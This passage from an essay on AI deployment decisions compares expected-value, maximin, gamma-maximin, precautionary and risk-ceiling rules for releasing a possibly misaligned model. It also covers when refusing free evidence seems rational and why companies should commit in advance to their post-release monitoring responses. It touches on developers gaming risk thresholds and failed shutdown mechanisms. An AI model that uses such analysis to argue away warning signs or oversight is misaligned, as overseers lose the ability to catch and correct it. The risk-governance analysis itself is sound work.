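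Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is and how much people give up to avoid it, which they can often judge without probabilities. This seems a sensible fix, but it reopens the dispute about whose lives count. Under this test, people who could easily do without the gain should avoid the catastrophe, but someone who accepts Bostrom's figures would have to give up 1,360 years of life to avoid losing 40.

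*Ambiguity-averse* rules use probabilities but penalise uncertainty about them. Under one such rule, gamma-maximin, the decision-maker calculates each option's expected value for every probability in the credible range and picks the option with the highest minimum. With a range from 0.93 to 0.98, deploying has a minimum expected value of −0.47, so the developer holds back. It deploys only when the whole range is above 0.952. Unlike maximin, this rule permits deployment once the developer has ruled out the low probabilities. Its weakness is that the decision to deploy depends on the lowest probability in the range. If one more adviser joins the panel and defends 0.90, the decision can change, even if all the others put the probability at 0.98.

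The *precautionary principle* has many versions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for it is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered harm that timely action could have prevented. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, uses a precise version in which an act is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, and neither is ruled out if they are equally likely to. Under this version, if misalignment counts as a catastrophe and holding back carries no risk of one, the developer must hold back whenever the probability of alignment is below 1. But if holding back leaves a 2% chance that a rival causes a catastrophe, the developer must deploy once the chance of catastrophe from deploying is below 2%, however little it gains.

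Stewart proves that this version contradicts another plausible principle, that an act gets better when probability shifts from a worse outcome to a better one. Suppose two ways of releasing a model each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. One brings a large benefit with probability 0.90 and a small one with probability 0.09, and the other reverses these figures. Only the first seems acceptable, but the precautionary rule allows both. A defender could drop the clause about ties, but Stewart's second result covers a version without it. Earlier defenders had replied that such proofs don't apply when people can't compare all the probabilities or values involved, but Stewart's proofs don't assume that they can. For a developer, though, the worse problem is that under the rule even a tiny difference in the risk of catastrophe outweighs any benefit.

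### Ceilings on risk

A *risk ceiling* allows risk up to a fixed limit. In aviation, the limit is one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. With a ceiling of 1% on the probability of misalignment, the developer deploys if the probability of alignment is at least 0.99 and otherwise holds back. The table compares decisions under this rule with those under the other rules.

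| Rule | Probability of alignment 0.97 | 0.9999 | Anywhere from 0.93 to 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Deploy | Deploy | Depends on the estimate |
| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Gamma-maximin | Deploy | Deploy | Hold back |
| Precautionary principle | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Ceiling of 1% | Hold back | Deploy | Hold back |

The main objection to a ceiling is that it doesn't account for what people gain by taking the risk, and may not account for how bad the harm would be. At 0.97, the 1% ceiling blocks a release with an expected value of +0.37. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, the same ceiling would permit a release at 0.991 with an expected value of about −8. A regulator can account for severity by setting lower ceilings for worse harms, but someone still has to estimate the risk.

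That is a serious obstacle for frontier AI. Most company frameworks set limits on a model's capabilities as a stand-in for limits on risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to makers of biological weapons, which addresses the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently. The EU's Code of Practice does commit its signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

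Many developers instead measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model may be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth can be 6.7 times as risky as the starting point without anyone breaking the rule.

### When it seems better not to look

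Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who maximises expected value. For such a person, looking at free evidence before a choice never makes the choice worse in expectation. Under some other decision rules, a person can reasonably refuse to look at the result of a free test.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rule for people who give extra weight to bad outcomes. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out how it works. The decision-maker starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. Their main example of the function is the square. Deploying is then worth

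−20 + 21 × p²,

and the threshold rises from 0.952 to about 0.976.

Suppose that a developer who follows this rule has a prior of 0.98. Deploying without a test is worth 0.168. Somebody now offers it a free test with a catch rate of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. A flag would lower the probability of alignment to 0.970, below the threshold, so the developer would hold back. After a clean result it would deploy. Judged beforehand, this plan leaves a 1.7% chance of −20, a 10.1% chance of 0 and an 88.2% chance of 1, and by Buchak's formula it is worth

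−20 + 20 × 0.983² + 1 × 0.882² = 0.104.

The developer does better by refusing the test, because its present and later judgments conflict. Today it thinks that cutting the chance of disaster from 2% to 1.7% isn't worth losing a tenth of its chance of success, but it knows that it would hold back anyway if the test raised a flag. Someone who maximises expected value would deploy whatever the result, so for them the test is worth zero.

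Ranges of probability can cause the same problem in another way. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe two urns with ten marbles each, where ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss selects an urn, and a bet on drawing black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the gambler learns which urn was selected, the chance of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. Under gamma-maximin the gambler then declines the bet, so it is worth paying almost 1 to avoid finding out.

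An AI company could face something similar if it has a reliable average for a group of models but knows little about each kind of model in the group. Learning which kind it has would replace a precise estimate with a wide range.

Someone who maximises expected value can do worse by looking at evidence if it isn't clear what the evidence shows. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives the example of an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of four directions. A glance narrows these to the true position and its two neighbours. If the true position is even-numbered, two of the three candidates are odd-numbered, and vice versa. An expected value maximiser who bets on "odd" or "even" after a glance will therefore be wrong every time.

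Some philosophers treat the refusal of free evidence as a reason to reject these rules. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends her rule against two critics, maintaining that people who follow it are rational. Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule for ranges, which excludes an option only if another is better on every probability in the range. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to refuse free evidence, though it may allow them to. But it can also leave the decision open. With a probability range of 0.93 to 0.98, it allows the developer either to deploy or to hold back.

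Ye's solution is to commit to a plan before seeing the evidence. More evidence makes more plans available, including the plan to ignore it, so it can't hurt someone who is certain to follow whichever plan looked best beforehand. In the example above, the developer would look at the test result and deploy even after a flag, as it would have done without looking. The test would then be worth zero instead of less than zero. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person should follow such a plan after changing their mind, and Ye doesn't try to settle that.

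### The trade-off inside a hard rule

Defenders of expected value can reply that the alternatives also weigh gains against losses, only earlier and less openly. Somebody who sets a 1% ceiling on the probability of misalignment acts as though misalignment were 99 times as bad as an aligned model is good. With gamma-maximin, the trade-off depends on who chose the range of probabilities, and with precaution, it depends on which outcomes count as catastrophic. Safety rules in established industries often make the weighing explicit. The ALARP principle requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means judging the cost of reducing them further.

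The reply is correct, but it doesn't follow that a developer should redo the calculation at every release. With the base numbers, raising the estimate from 0.94 to 0.96 changes the expected value from −0.26 to +0.16. Nobody can measure alignment that precisely, and a company eager to launch can probably find a reason to raise its estimate by two points. If a ceiling was fixed a year earlier, the company at least has only one number left to argue about.

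The company can still argue about that number. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A ceiling is therefore much more useful if someone outside the company estimates the risk. It makes sense to use expected value to choose the ceiling, stating openly what the gains are and who is at risk, and then to apply the ceiling as written. Gan's calculations show that even this can fail if no feasible amount of safety research would bring the risk below the ceiling in time.

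### Deciding beforehand what each result will trigger

Once a company has released a model, it has customers, income and public assurances to protect, which give it reasons to interpret a warning in the model's favor. The maker of Makena contested the drug's withdrawal after a large trial found no benefit.

A slightly generous reading of the evidence can change the decision. Suppose a developer released a model at a prior of 0.97, and monitoring now raises a flag that is five times as likely from a misaligned model as from an aligned one. The probability of alignment drops to 0.87. If all the gain and loss still lie ahead, keeping the model in use has an expected value of −1.81. But if the team persuades itself that the flag is only one and a half times as likely from a misaligned model, the probability is 0.956, just above the threshold, and the model stays in use. *Risk thresholds for frontier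 AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) raises the problem of motivated reasoning in its discussion of risk ceilings, and the problem applies at least as much to deciding whether to withdraw a model.

O'Brien and colleagues advise deciding on responses before release, which helps here, but the developer should also write down in advance how it will interpret each kind of result. A binding commitment to respond can determine whether the release is justified. With half the loss recoverable, deploying at a prior of 0.93 was worth 0.23. If the developer would act on the evidence only half the time, the recoverable share falls to a quarter and the release is worth −0.12.

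Commitments can also do harm if they tie a company to a test too weak to be worth acting on. A list of triggers also can't cover failures that nobody has imagined, and new models have produced many of those. To handle this, a company could let staff be more cautious than the plan whenever they like, but require approval from outside the company before they are less cautious. The plan also needs a default for results that nobody can explain, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for possible false alarms. Developers should rehearse the plan too, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when the company needed it.
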